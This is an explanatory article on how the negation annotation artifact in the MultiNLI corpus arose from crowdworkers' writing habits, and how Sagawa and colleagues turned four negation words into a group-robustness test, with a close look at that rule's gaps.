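# The negation split of MultiNLI: how an annotation artifact became a test of group robustness

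## Natural language inference and the MultiNLI corpus

In natural language inference, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the hypothesis "There was a short period of time where no one spoke" follows from the premise "There was silence for a moment", so the correct label is entailment.

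The pair comes from MultiNLI (the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus), a collection of about 433,000 sentence pairs that paid online workers wrote and labelled. The answer is obvious to a person, but a model may well get it wrong, because elsewhere in MultiNLI a "no" in the hypothesis usually goes with the label contradiction. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) uses the pair to illustrate an exception to this pattern. The paper also introduced the negation split, which sorts MultiNLI into six groups by label and by whether the hypothesis contains one of four negation words (*nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*). A model is scored by its accuracy on the group where it does worst. The silence pair belongs to the smallest group, entailment with a negation word.

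### What the labels mean

*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017), which introduced MultiNLI, defines three labels for a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is entailment if the hypothesis is necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true, contradiction if the hypothesis is necessarily false or inappropriate whenever the premise is true, and neutral if neither condition applies.

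In practice, a hypothesis can be labeled entailment without following necessarily from its premise. Teachers at Stanford (2020) describe the task as "commonsense reasoning, rather than strict logic", and the examples fit that description. On the corpus's home page, *MultiNLI*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman show a premise from the 9/11 Commission's report in which people "began to line up for a White House tour" at the other end of Pennsylvania Avenue. The hypothesis is that people formed a line at the end of Pennsylvania Avenue. The label is entailment because an ordinary reader would take the premise that way, although strictly, people could begin to line up and give up before there is a line.

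The labels also rest on the usually unstated assumption that both sentences describe the same event. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) discusses a pair in which one sentence says a boat sank in the Pacific and the other says a boat sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe the same boat, but the pair is neutral if there may be two. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find contradictions only between sweeping universal claims, but those who always assume one have to say that a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about what somebody had for lunch. Bowman and colleagues avoided most of this problem by collecting pairs in which both sentences were tied to a single concrete scene.

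### How workers wrote the pairs

Before 2015, researchers had few pairs to train on. The main hand-labelled sets came from the Recognizing Textual Entailment competitions and held fewer than a thousand examples each. Bowman and colleagues then built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,152 pairs. They reached that size by paying people to write the hypotheses.

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, took part. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, without the photo, and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. In the instructions, the example caption was "Two dogs are running through a field". The true alternative was "There are animals outdoors", the possible one was "Some puppies are running to catch a stick", and the false one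 was "The pets are sitting on a couch". The false caption contradicts the original only if both describe the same dogs, which they do because both refer to the same photo.

Each worker starts with a relation and writes a sentence to fit it, rather than deciding how two existing sentences relate. This guarantees nearly equal numbers of the three labels, which is convenient for training. It also means that every hypothesis was written to be right, wrong or noncommittal, and people have habits when they write this way. Bowman and colleagues found a few workers reusing the same sentence for many different captions and added a warning to the instructions. They also found that workers kept their hypotheses about as short as they could, at around seven words.

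Williams and colleagues kept this method for MultiNLI and changed the premises. They considered SNLI too narrow, since image captions describe only concrete visual scenes, and too easy, since the best models had already come within a few points of human accuracy. Their premises come from ten sources of American English:

- Nine are from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of texts and transcripts: face-to-face conversations, telephone conversations, government documents, fundraising letters, the 9/11 Commission's report, non-fiction from Oxford University Press, *Slate* magazine, Berlitz travel guides, and short pieces on linguistics from *Verbatim*.
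- The tenth is fiction, including works by Isaac Asimov and Agatha Christie.

The training pairs come only from the fiction, government, *Slate*, telephone and travel genres. The development set (the pairs researchers use to check a model while they are still adjusting it) and the test set cover all ten genres, so researchers can also measure how well a model handles genres it wasn't trained on.

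The 387 workers who wrote sentences for MultiNLI saw one of five versions of the instructions, depending on the genre. Workers given the version for written non-fiction had to write one sentence that was "definitely correct" about the situation or event in the premise, one that "might be correct" and one that was "definitely incorrect". Three text boxes, one per label, appeared below the instructions.

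The negation artifact began with the sentences workers typed into the third box, where they had to contradict the premise. In one telephone premise, a speaker recalls in a rambling way that someone else noticed something and that it was really funny. The hypothesis written to contradict it is "No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all." The worker negated the premise piece by piece, which is probably about the quickest way to produce a false sentence. A contradiction can also be written without a negation word. In an example on the corpus's home page, a speaker on the telephone talks about August, "when everybody's on vacation", and a worker contradicted this by writing that August is a blackout month for vacations in the company.

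Williams and colleagues noticed the link between negation and contradiction themselves. They used a parser to identify negation and found it in 31% of the development pairs, and 48% of those pairs were contradictions. For most of the other phenomena they checked, the most common label covered only about a third of the pairs. Their baseline models also did slightly better than usual on pairs with negation, and they suspected that the models "may be tracking it as a predictor" of contradiction. They discussed this in only a couple of sentences, but it began to look like a serious problem with the corpus in 2018, when other researchers showed that a classifier could often guess the label from the hypothesis alone.

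| | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of premises | photo captions | ten genres of speech and writing |
| Training pairs | 550,152 | 392,702 |
| Development pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Test pairs | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mean length of premise, in words | 14.1 | 22.3 |
| Validated pairs on which all five labels agree | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Validated pairs where the vote confirmed the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
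| Validated pairs with no majority | 2.0% | 1.8% |

### Gold labels

The last three rows of the table concern a check on the labels. A worker who tries to write a false sentence may write one that other readers do not find false, so both teams had part of their data checked by vote. Four other workers each chose a label for the finished pair. Their labels and that of the worker who wrote the hypothesis make five votes, and any label with at least three becomes the gold label, which is treated as correct.

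The votes on a single pair can be split among all three labels. In one SNLI pair the premise is "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella" and the hypothesis is "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The writer meant it as neutral, since the costume might be anything. Two of the four checkers agreed, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction. Counting the writer's label, neutral got three of the five votes and became the gold label. Where no label gets three votes, the pair stays in the corpus with a dash in place of a gold label, and researchers still leave such pairs out of their evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of what the task can offer in the age of large language models, used the development sets of both corpora and dropped the MultiNLI pairs without a gold label.

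Williams and colleagues were surprised to find that annotator agreement on MultiNLI was almost identical to SNLI's, since instructions built around photo captions might not have carried over to government reports.

In MultiNLI, though, only the development and test pairs went through the vote. For the training pairs, "gold label" means the label the writer was aiming at. Among the pairs that were checked, the vote overturned the writer's label in 5.6% of cases and produced no majority in another 1.8%, so perhaps 7% of the training labels would fail the same check. This matters for the negation split because Sagawa and colleagues made it by pooling the official training and development sets and reshuffling them. By the sizes in the table, about 95% of its pairs, including those used for testing, have only one worker's label.

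### Training a model and scoring it

The standard model for the negation split is BERT, a neural network that Google researchers released in 2018. They first trained it on large amounts of unlabelled text, a stage called pretraining, in which it learned general regularities of English by guessing missing words. To fine-tune the pretrained network, a researcher adds a small output layer for the task at hand and continues training for a short while on labelled examples. In the set-up that Bao and Barzilay (2022) describe for the split in *Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection*, BERT's final layer produces a list of numbers for a special token that stands for the whole input, and the added layer converts those numbers into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

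The approach worked well on MultiNLI. When Williams and colleagues released the corpus, always guessing the most common label scored about 36% on the official test set, and their best baseline scored about 72%. *BERT* (Devlin et al., 2018) reported 86.7%, 4.6 percentage points above the previous best.

Fine-tuning needs a goal, and the ordinary one is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. For each training example the researcher computes a loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability and large when it does not. ERM looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible:

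$$\hat\theta_{\mathrm{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, $n$ is the number of training examples, $x_i$ is a premise with its hypothesis, $y_i$ is the correct label and $\ell$ is the loss. "Risk" is the statistical term for expected loss, and "empirical" means that the average is taken over the training examples. Every example has the same weight, so a kind of sentence pair that makes up 1% of the training data has 1% of the weight in the average. ERM can therefore favor a model that handles that 1% badly if doing so improves its performance on the other 99%.

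Average test accuracy, the share of correct answers on pairs that the model did not train on, can also hide errors on rare kinds of pairs. When the test pairs come from the same pool as the training pairs, kinds that are rare in training are rare in the test too. A model that gets every pair of one kind wrong can still score 98% if that kind makes up 2% of the test set, and the score does not show where the errors are.

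A model's errors tend not to fall at random, because models pick up spurious correlations, which are links between a feature of the input and the label that hold in the training data but can't be expected to hold everywhere the model is used. Sagawa and colleagues call them "misleading heuristics that work for most training examples but do not always hold". Their clearest example is Waterbirds, a dataset they built to contain such a correlation. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that in training 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. A model that looks only at the background will be right on 95% of the training images, but it will call a mallard in a bamboo forest a landbird.

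The negation words in MultiNLI occurred naturally in the sentences workers wrote. They are part of the meaning that a model has to judge, unlike a bamboo forest behind a mallard, which is separate from the bird. Sagawa and colleagues contrast the silence example with another pair from the corpus, in which the premise is "The economy could be still better", the hypothesis is "The economy has never been better", and the label is contradiction. Without *never*, the two sentences would not contradict each other. The correlation that Sagawa and colleagues call spurious is between the mere presence of such a word and the label. A model that relies on it labels the economy pair correctly and the silence pair incorrectly.

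## Annotation artifacts: how the hypothesis alone gives away the label

The label of a pair should depend on both of its sentences. *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (Tsuchiya, 2018) illustrates this with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool". The hypothesis follows from the premise that two boys are swimming in the pool, contradicts the premise that two women are swimming there, and is neutral to the premise that two girls are playing basketball. Someone who sees only the hypothesis can't tell which label is correct, so in a corpus with nearly equal numbers of the three labels, a classifier that never sees the premise should be right about a third of the time.

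In SNLI and MultiNLI such a classifier does much better, because of the way workers wrote the hypotheses. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gave the patterns responsible their usual name, annotation artifacts. These are patterns that the framing of the writing task leaves in the data, and they help a classifier find the label without doing any inference. One example is the link between negation and contradiction, which Williams and colleagues had mentioned briefly.

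### Guessing without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. They trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a sentence as an unordered bag of words and pairs of neighbouring words, on hypotheses and their labels without the premises. It classified 67.0% of the SNLI test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI it scored 53.9% on the matched set (pairs from the genres used in training) and 52.3% on the mismatched set (pairs from other genres), compared with 35.4% and 35.2% for the same baseline.

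Two other teams ran nearly the same experiment that year. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained InferSent, a neural network that had done well on SNLI, on the hypotheses alone. Tsuchiya used naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. It estimates how often each word occurs under each label and multiplies the estimates as if the words were independent.

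| Classifier that sees only the hypothesis | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| Naive Bayes (Tsuchiya) | 63.3% | not run | not run |
| fastText (Gururangan and colleagues) | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
| InferSent, hypothesis only (Poliak and colleagues) | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

On SNLI the neural network beats naive Bayes by less than six points. Since naive Bayes does not use word order, most of the signal must come from which words the workers chose.

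The hypothesis alone reveals less about the label in MultiNLI than in SNLI, but still a lot. When Gururangan and colleagues retrained the Decomposable Attention Model, a respectable system of the time that reads the premise, it scored 72.0% on the matched set. That is 36.6 points better than guessing, and fastText achieves half of that gain without the premise.

A good score without the premise doesn't always come from an artifact. Poliak and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only model on ten datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. But of the six, the model's accuracy was highest on a dataset that researchers had converted automatically from another kind of annotation. Its hypotheses ascribe properties to things, for example that some experts were sentient, or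 that a campaign was. The model scored 86.6% there, compared with 65.4% for the baseline and 80.6% for the best published system, which did use the premise. Experts are sentient and campaigns aren't, so at least part of that score comes from ordinary knowledge about the world. The hypothesis-only test shows that the premise is unnecessary, but finding out why requires looking at the words in the hypotheses.

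A classifier that sees only the hypothesis can fail to beat the majority rate even when a dataset contains artifacts. Tsuchiya ran naive Bayes on the hypotheses alone in SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), a smaller corpus that draws on the same photo captions as SNLI but whose sentences researchers derived from the originals with hand-written rules. The classifier predicted "neutral" for 4,919 of the 4,927 test pairs and scored 56.7%, exactly the share of pairs with that label. With a majority that large, a cue has to be very strong to change the prediction. Tsuchiya suspects that human writing explains the difference from SNLI, and it may, but SICK has cues of its own. As Gururangan and colleagues mention, Lai and Hockenmaier had found in 2014 that negation was highly predictive there too.

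### Easy pairs and hard pairs

Gururangan and colleagues also tested whether models that see the premise rely on these cues. In each test set, they put the pairs that fastText had classified correctly from the hypothesis alone in an Easy set and the rest in a Hard set. They then trained three strong models on the full training data, premises included, and scored them on both sets. On matched MultiNLI, the best model, DIIN, classified 87.6% of the Easy pairs and 64.1% of the Hard pairs correctly, while the Decomposable Attention Model scored 85.3% and 55.8%. On SNLI, DIIN scored higher on both sets, at 93.4% and 72.7%, but the gap was similar. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models rely heavily on artifacts and that researchers had overestimated the field's progress.

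The gap alone doesn't quite establish this. The Hard pairs lack the cues or have cues that point to the wrong label, but they may also be harder for other reasons. Tsuchiya made a similar split of SNLI with naive Bayes and added a more direct check. After training two neural networks on complete pairs, Tsuchiya replaced every word of the test premises with the symbol for an unknown word. The networks still scored 66.0% and 56.7% on the easy pairs, where always giving the most common label would score about 37%. On the hard pairs they scored about a third, which is chance. The networks had learned to work from the hypothesis alone, although nothing in their training forced them to.

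### Which words, and how strongly

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label in the training hypotheses:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)}$$

Here $p(w,c)$ is the probability of finding word $w$ together with label $c$, and $p(w)$ and $p(c)$ are their overall probabilities. If the word and the label were independent, the numerator and denominator would be equal and the logarithm would be zero. The fraction equals $p(c \mid w)/p(c)$, so PMI compares the label's share among occurrences of the word with its share in the whole corpus.

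*IndoNLI* (Mahendra, Aji and colleagues, 2021) reports the counts behind its PMI values, so the calculation can be done by hand. Its Indonesian pairs were collected by a procedure adapted from MultiNLI's. In the hypotheses produced by lay writers, the word *tidak* ("no" or "not") has a count of 2,905, of which 2,319 (79.8%) are in contradictions. Contradictions make up 33.6% of the lay-written pairs, so the PMI is log₂(0.798 / 0.336) ≈ log₂(2.37) ≈ 1.25. The maximum, for a word that occurred only in contradictions, is 1.57.

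Rare words can easily get the maximum raw PMI. A word that appears only three times, each time in a contradiction by chance, scores 1.57. In the Indonesian counts, *apapun* ("anything") appears 70 times, 67 of them in contradictions, so its raw PMI is 1.51. That is well above the score for *tidak*, although *apapun* could help a classifier with far fewer pairs.

Gururangan and colleagues therefore applied add-100 smoothing. They added 100 to the count of every word with every label before computing the probabilities. Under that rule *apapun* would have 167 of 370 occurrences in contradictions, and its PMI would drop to about 0.4. *Tidak* would have 2,419 of 3,205 and keep a PMI of about 1.2. The invented counts swamp a rare word and barely touch a common one, so the words at the top of the list are both one-sided and reasonably frequent. (The published Indonesian values, 1.24 for *tidak*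 and 1.20 for *apapun*, fit a much lighter smoothing of about 10.)

In MultiNLI, the top five words for contradiction all relate to negation. The table lists them with some of the top words for the other two labels.

| Label | Top words by PMI, with the share of that label's training hypotheses that contain each |
|---|---|
| Contradiction | *never* 5.0%, *no* 7.6%, *nothing* 1.4%, *any* 4.1%, *none* 0.1% |
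| Neutral | *because* 4.1%, *many* 2.2%, *popular* 0.7% |
| Entailment | *something* 0.9%, *sometimes* 0.2% |

*Any* isn't a negation word, but it often appears with one, as in an SNLI hypothesis about a woman who "is not taking money for any of her sticks". The entailment list also includes *some*, *yes* and *various*. Vague words help a worker write a sentence that is certainly true, since "some" can replace whatever number the premise gives. A neutral sentence must be plausible but left open by the premise, so the worker can add a reason with *because* or say that something is popular.

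SNLI's top five words for contradiction include *nobody* and *no*, but also *sleeping* and *cat*, which reflect the photographs the dataset is based on. *Sleeping* contradicts any activity, and *cat* is probably on the list because so many of the pictures show dogs.

All of these words are uncommon. At most 18.2% of MultiNLI contradictions contain any of the five words in the table, so more than four in five contain none. In SNLI, *nobody* is a nearly perfect sign of contradiction but appears in only 0.1% of contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues stress that even the most telling words are infrequent. The artifacts must therefore be diverse, and workers must have had many habits. FastText reached 53.9% on MultiNLI by adding up many small cues, only some of which came from negation.

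Hypothesis length is another artifact. In SNLI the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. This is probably because workers made entailed sentences by deleting words from the premise and neutral ones by adding a detail. Gururangan and colleagues found that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the other hypotheses.

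Hypothesis length is a weaker clue to the label in MultiNLI, but neutral hypotheses still tend to be longer. In a sample of about 3,000 pairs from the corpus (Vania, Chen and Bowman, 2020, *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*), neutral hypotheses averaged 11.0 words, entailed ones 9.7 and contradictions 9.4.

### Why workers reached for negation

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers settled on rules of thumb that let them write quickly, such as denying part of the premise. On their poster, they show a premise about an older man with a red cap who is painting the Golden Gate Bridge. The worker's false sentence is "Nobody wears a cap."

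Poliak and colleagues came to a similar view from SNLI's contradictions. They looked for words that occur mostly under one label. Of the ten most frequent such words for contradiction, four express what they call universal negation (*Nobody*, *no*, *alone* and *empty*) and three relate to sleep. All 52 occurrences of *Nobody* were in contradictions. A hypothesis that says the people in a photo are asleep or absent contradicts almost any caption, so the worker hardly needs to read the caption closely. They add that the protocol gave workers no reason to look for less obvious contradictions.

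Gururangan and colleagues also suspect that the two-dogs example in SNLI's instructions influenced what workers wrote. *Animal* and *outdoors*, which echo the example's true sentence, are both among SNLI's top words for entailment, and many of the workers' neutral sentences add a purpose, as the example's does. But the example can't explain the negation, because its false sentence contains no negation word. Workers seem more likely to have used negation because it was a convenient way to deny the premise.

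If that is right, the cue should vanish when nobody has to write a sentence to fit a label. Vania and colleagues collected data that can test this. They repeated MultiNLI's writing procedure on news and Wikipedia text, and also tried two procedures in which software assembled the pairs and workers only chose the label. In one, the software searched large text collections for pairs of similar sentences. In the other, it paired an English sentence from Wikipedia with a machine translation of a matching sentence in another language.

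In the written sets, the top three contradiction words were *never*, *no* and *any* for news and *never*, *not* and *any* for Wikipedia. In the MultiNLI sample, they were *no* (with a PMI of 1.03), *never* and *any*. In the three sets that software assembled, no negation word made the top three. Words such as *census*, *population* and *points* did, probably because of the topics that happened to be in the data.

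This is good evidence that the negation cue comes from having people write hypotheses to order, although each set supplied only about 3,000 pairs for the word counts. In the assembled sets, word overlap between premise and hypothesis was a much stronger sign of entailment than in the written ones, so one cue had replaced another. The assembled sets were also about twice as large for the same money, but models trained on them did worse overall. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, averaged 56.6% over nine test sets after training on the written news pairs, 53.6% after the written Wikipedia pairs, and between 48.7% and 53.8% after the assembled sets. Vania and colleagues concluded that writing was still the best method known.

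The other obvious remedy is to use better writers. Mahendra and colleagues used 27 computer science students as lay writers and five of their own team, each with at least seven years in language processing, as expert writers. They also told the experts to note the linguistic phenomena that each pair tested and to spread their pairs reasonably across them. The best hypothesis-only model scored 59.8% on the lay writers' test pairs, where guessing would give 36.7%, and 46.0% on the experts' pairs, where guessing would give 34.9%.

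Mahendra and colleagues point out that they trained these models only on lay data, so the experts may have had habits that the models never learned. The word counts don't have this problem, because they come from the experts' own hypotheses. In these, 205 of the 329 occurrences of *tidak* (62.3%) are in contradictions, and its PMI is 0.84, compared with 79.8% and 1.24 for the lay writers. The experts relied on *tidak* less, but it was still their strongest indicator of contradiction.

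Results on MedNLI suggest that the extra instruction, rather than the writers' expertise, made the difference, though the comparison is loose. Doctors wrote MedNLI's hypotheses, and its premises come from the records of intensive care patients. The doctors knew their subject well, but they had the usual task of writing a sentence to fit each label. In *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, Herlihy and Rudinger (2021) trained fastText on the hypotheses alone, and it labelled 62.6% of the test pairs correctly, against 33.3% for guessing. That is higher than its score on MultiNLI. On MedNLI, it was most accurate on contradictions.

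Doctors contradicted a premise either by negating it or by reporting that the patient was well. Herlihy and Rudinger's top phrases for contradiction include "no treatment" and "no history of falls", but also "normal breathing", "normal heart rhythm" and "normal vision". These findings are rare in intensive care, so "normal" signals contradiction much as "not" does. Of the pairs that fit this pattern, 83.8% were contradictions. A list of negation words would therefore catch only some of them. Hypothesis length did not help predict the label, since hypotheses averaged between five and six words under every label.

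### Balancing the cues

Gururangan and colleagues warned against removing the easy examples, because this can replace one artifact with another. In their example, a researcher removes every contradiction that contains *no*, which leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses. A model trained on the remaining data can then learn that *no* means "not a contradiction".

Gururangan and colleagues also objected that easy examples often contain real inference. A model ought to learn that a dog is an animal, even if workers wrote "animal" so often that the word alone suggests entailment. Each pair is a correct example of its label, but certain kinds of entailment, neutral and contradiction sentences appear far too often. They therefore advised balancing the cues across the labels instead of eliminating them. For *no*, this would mean including enough entailed and neutral hypotheses with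 the word that its presence no longer favors contradiction.

How to do this was less clear. They suggested changing the prompts or how workers are trained, or having a program flag sentences that follow an overused pattern, and they left the work to others. Herlihy and Rudinger later doubted that changing the prompts could avoid such habits without introducing new, "corrective" artifacts.

Another option is to keep the examples as written and change how much each one counts. In the Indonesian data, the 586 occurrences of *tidak* outside contradictions would each have to count about eight times for the word to be equally common under all three labels. *No More Distractions* (Chen, 2024), a student project, tried this on SNLI by copying training pairs in which a cue word appears with one of its less usual labels. Balancing ten words enlarged the training set by about 9%, and test accuracy rose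 from 89.15% to 89.67%. Accuracy on pairs with the less usual label rose or held steady for every word in the table of results, but for a few words, such as *outdoors*, it fell on pairs with the usual label. The differences are small and some of the words appear in few test pairs, so the result is at most suggestive.

Balancing also works one cue at a time. Copying examples for ten words leaves every other word as it was, along with sentence length and whatever else fastText had picked up. It requires choosing the cue in advance and knowing each training pair's label and whether the pair contains the cue. Sagawa and colleagues had already grouped MultiNLI by label and the presence of negation in 2019, and they proposed a training method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss.

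## The four-word rule that turns negation into a yes-or-no attribute

Gururangan and colleagues had measured, word by word, how strongly negation was linked to contradiction and how often each word appeared. Sagawa and colleagues needed a cruder, yes-or-no attribute to sort sentence pairs into groups. They gave a pair the negation attribute if its hypothesis contained *nobody*, *no*, *never* or *nothing*, regardless of where the word appeared or what it negated.

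Treating the four words as a single yes-or-no attribute keeps the number of groups manageable, since three labels then give six groups. A separate attribute for each word would give 16 combinations and 48 groups, many with few or no pairs. Even with six groups, the smallest (entailment with a negation word) has only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs, or 0.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues use the attribute only to form the groups for scoring and for their training method, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO). The model never receives the attribute as input.

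### Where the four words come from

The four words appear together in one sentence of Gururangan and colleagues' 2018 paper: "Negation words such as *nobody*, *no*, *never* and *nothing* are strong indicators of contradiction." Sagawa and colleagues cite that paper for their rule and keep the words in the same order, but they use the four examples as the complete list.

The 2018 sentence covers both SNLI and MultiNLI, so the evidence for the four words comes from two corpora. *Never*, *no* and *nothing* are among the five words with the highest PMI for contradiction in MultiNLI, while *nobody* appears only in the SNLI list.

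Together, *never*, *no* and *nothing* appear in at most 14.0% of the contradictions in MultiNLI's training data, and *nobody* probably adds little. So the rule classifies roughly six in seven contradictions as having no negation. Some have none, like the hypothesis about August being a blackout month for vacations, and others use a negative word that isn't on the list.

The remaining two words in the MultiNLI top five are *none* and *any*. Leaving out *none* matters little because it is so rare, but *any* is nearly three times as common in contradictions as *nothing*. Sagawa and colleagues may have left out *any* because it isn't a negation word, or because it isn't in the sentence they cited, but it is a clue to the label like the others.

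*Not* is the most ordinary negation word in English, but it is missing from both top-five lists, probably because workers also used it often in entailed and neutral hypotheses. Gururangan and colleagues clearly regarded it as part of the artifact, since they illustrate workers' use of negation with the hypothesis about the woman who is not taking money for her sticks, and they put the *not* in bold. Under the four-word rule, that hypothesis counts as having no negation. *Not* was also among the top three contradiction words in the Wikipedia pairs that Vania and colleagues collected.

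The rule therefore follows neither of the two principles that might justify it, which are to list words that predict the label or to list words that negate. It omits *any*, which predicts the label, as well as the negating words *not*, *n't*, *without*, *neither* and perhaps verbs such as *fail* and *refuse*.

### Capital letters, punctuation and "no one"

The rule as Sagawa and colleagues word it doesn't specify how to treat capital letters or punctuation. This matters because *no* and *nobody* often open a sentence and *nothing* often closes one. A search for the lower-case word with a space on either side would miss the negation in "No one noticed" and "He said nothing."

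A search for the letters *no* anywhere in the sentence would instead flag too many sentences, because *know*, *now*, *another* and *not* all contain them. The group sizes make it very unlikely that the rule works this way. The entailments it flags make up only 0.7% of the training pairs, and entailments whose hypothesis contains one of those common words must make up far more than that.

*No one* counts as negation. Sagawa and colleagues mark the hypothesis of the silence pair, which includes "no one spoke", as having negation, and *no* is the only listed word in it. *No longer* and *no more* also count for the same reason. The spelling *no-one* is less certain because the result depends on how the software handles the hyphen.

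Sagawa and colleagues released a script with their code, `generate_multinli.py`, that determines details such as how capitals and full stops are treated. It writes a file that records, for each pair, whether the pair belongs to the training, validation or test set and whether it contains a negation word. The released training code reads this file, so everyone who uses the file works with the same split and negation values. Sagawa and colleagues offer the script to anyone who wants to try a different attribute, but warn that running it again won't reproduce their exact dataset because the random seed differs.

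### What the rule gets wrong

The table shows the rule's results for nine invented hypotheses, assuming it matches whole words and ignores capitals and punctuation. For comparison, it also shows the results with the 17-word list from *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi, 2022).

| Hypothesis | Four-word rule | 17-word list | Is the main claim negative? |
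|---|---|---|---|
| He never left. | yes | yes | yes |
| He did not leave. | no | yes | yes |
| None of the guests left. | no | yes | yes |
| She failed to come. | no | yes | yes |
| He left without a coat. | no | no | no, only the coat |
| The man with no hat left. | yes | yes | no, only the hat |
| No doubt he left. | yes | yes | no |
| The critics had nothing but praise. | yes | yes | no |
| It is his best film yet. | no | yes | no |

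The sentences are deliberately awkward, so their proportions can't be used to estimate those in the corpus. But they contain two different errors with different consequences.

The rule misses the negation in "He did not leave", "None of the guests left" and "She failed to come", so these hypotheses go into the groups without negation. Suppose a model has learned that *not* signals contradiction, and it wrongly answers "contradiction" when "He did not leave" follows from the premise. The mistake counts against the group of entailments without a negation word, which is more than forty times the size of the group of entailments with one. A few hundred such mistakes would barely change the larger group's accuracy, so the model could rely heavily on *not* with little effect on its worst-group score.

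The other error occurs when a listed word doesn't negate the sentence. "No doubt he left" is a confident statement that he left, and "nothing but praise" means a lot of praise. Such sentences don't belong in the negation group if the aim is to find out how well a model handles negation. But they are good tests of whether a model reacts to the mere presence of *no*, perhaps better than sentences with real negation.

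"The man with no hat left" is an intermediate case. The *no* negates only a detail, and many premises would determine the label without it. Such cases may be common. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, found that one can often ignore the negations in existing benchmarks and still judge the pair correctly.

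Group DRO can still help when the attribute it trains with is only a rough one. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the model classifies hair as blond or dark and the spurious attribute is gender. Instead of gender labels, they gave group DRO labels for wearing lipstick and for four distractors, such as eyeglasses and smiling. The model reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7% when it trained with gender labels and 37.8% with ERM.

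The four words may well be as good a proxy for negation as lipstick is for gender. But on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues also had gender labels and could score the model against them. On MultiNLI, the same four words define the groups in both the training and test data, so the test can't show what the words miss.

### Negation in the premise

The rule does not use the premise, which makes sense for an annotation artifact because workers wrote only the hypotheses. But whether a negative hypothesis contradicts its premise depends on whether the premise is negative too.

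Chen and colleagues print a MultiNLI pair that shows how much this can matter. The premise is "So far, no promising treatments exist according to Larry Gentilello." The hypothesis is "Larry Gentilello asserted that effective treatments already exist, not just treatments that hold promise." The hypothesis contradicts the premise by removing the *no*. MultiNLI labels the pair entailment, which Chen and colleagues list as an annotation error.

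The four-word rule classifies this pair as having no negation because the only *no* is in the premise. The 17-word list classifies it as having negation, but only because the list includes *not* and the hypothesis contains "not just", which doesn't deny anything. Neither method detects the word that decides the relation between the two sentences.

### Longer lists and other detectors

Chen and colleagues built their list for both MultiNLI and FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model must decide whether evidence supports or refutes a claim. They merged the negation words from Gururangan and colleagues' paper with words that earlier work had found to suggest refusal or failure. Besides the four words, the list has *not*, *none* and *neither*, the adverbs *yet* and *only*, the adjectives *unable* and *incapable*, and three forms each of *refuse* and *fail*. Adding *not* closes the largest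 gap in the four-word rule, but the longer list also wrongly flags sentences such as "It is his best film yet". It still lacks *without* and *n't*, so "He didn't leave" would count as negated only if the software first expands the contraction.

The longer list makes the minority groups several times larger. One of the two minority groups (entailment or neutral, with a listed word) has 12,345 of the 392,702 training pairs, or 3.1%. Chen and colleagues put neutral pairs with a listed word at about 3.5% of their test set. Under the four-word rule, the smallest group is 0.7% of the training set. Sagawa and colleagues reshuffled the corpus and Chen and colleagues didn't, but reshuffling alone could hardly produce a difference that large.

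The longer list also weakens the link with contradiction. The 12,345 pairs are 17.7% of all training pairs with a listed word, so about 69,700 pairs, or nearly 18% of the training set, contain one. If the other minority group is about the same size, contradictions make up roughly 65% of those pairs. This estimate can't be far off, because Chen and colleagues' remarks on their test set imply that the smallest group there is about 3% of the pairs.

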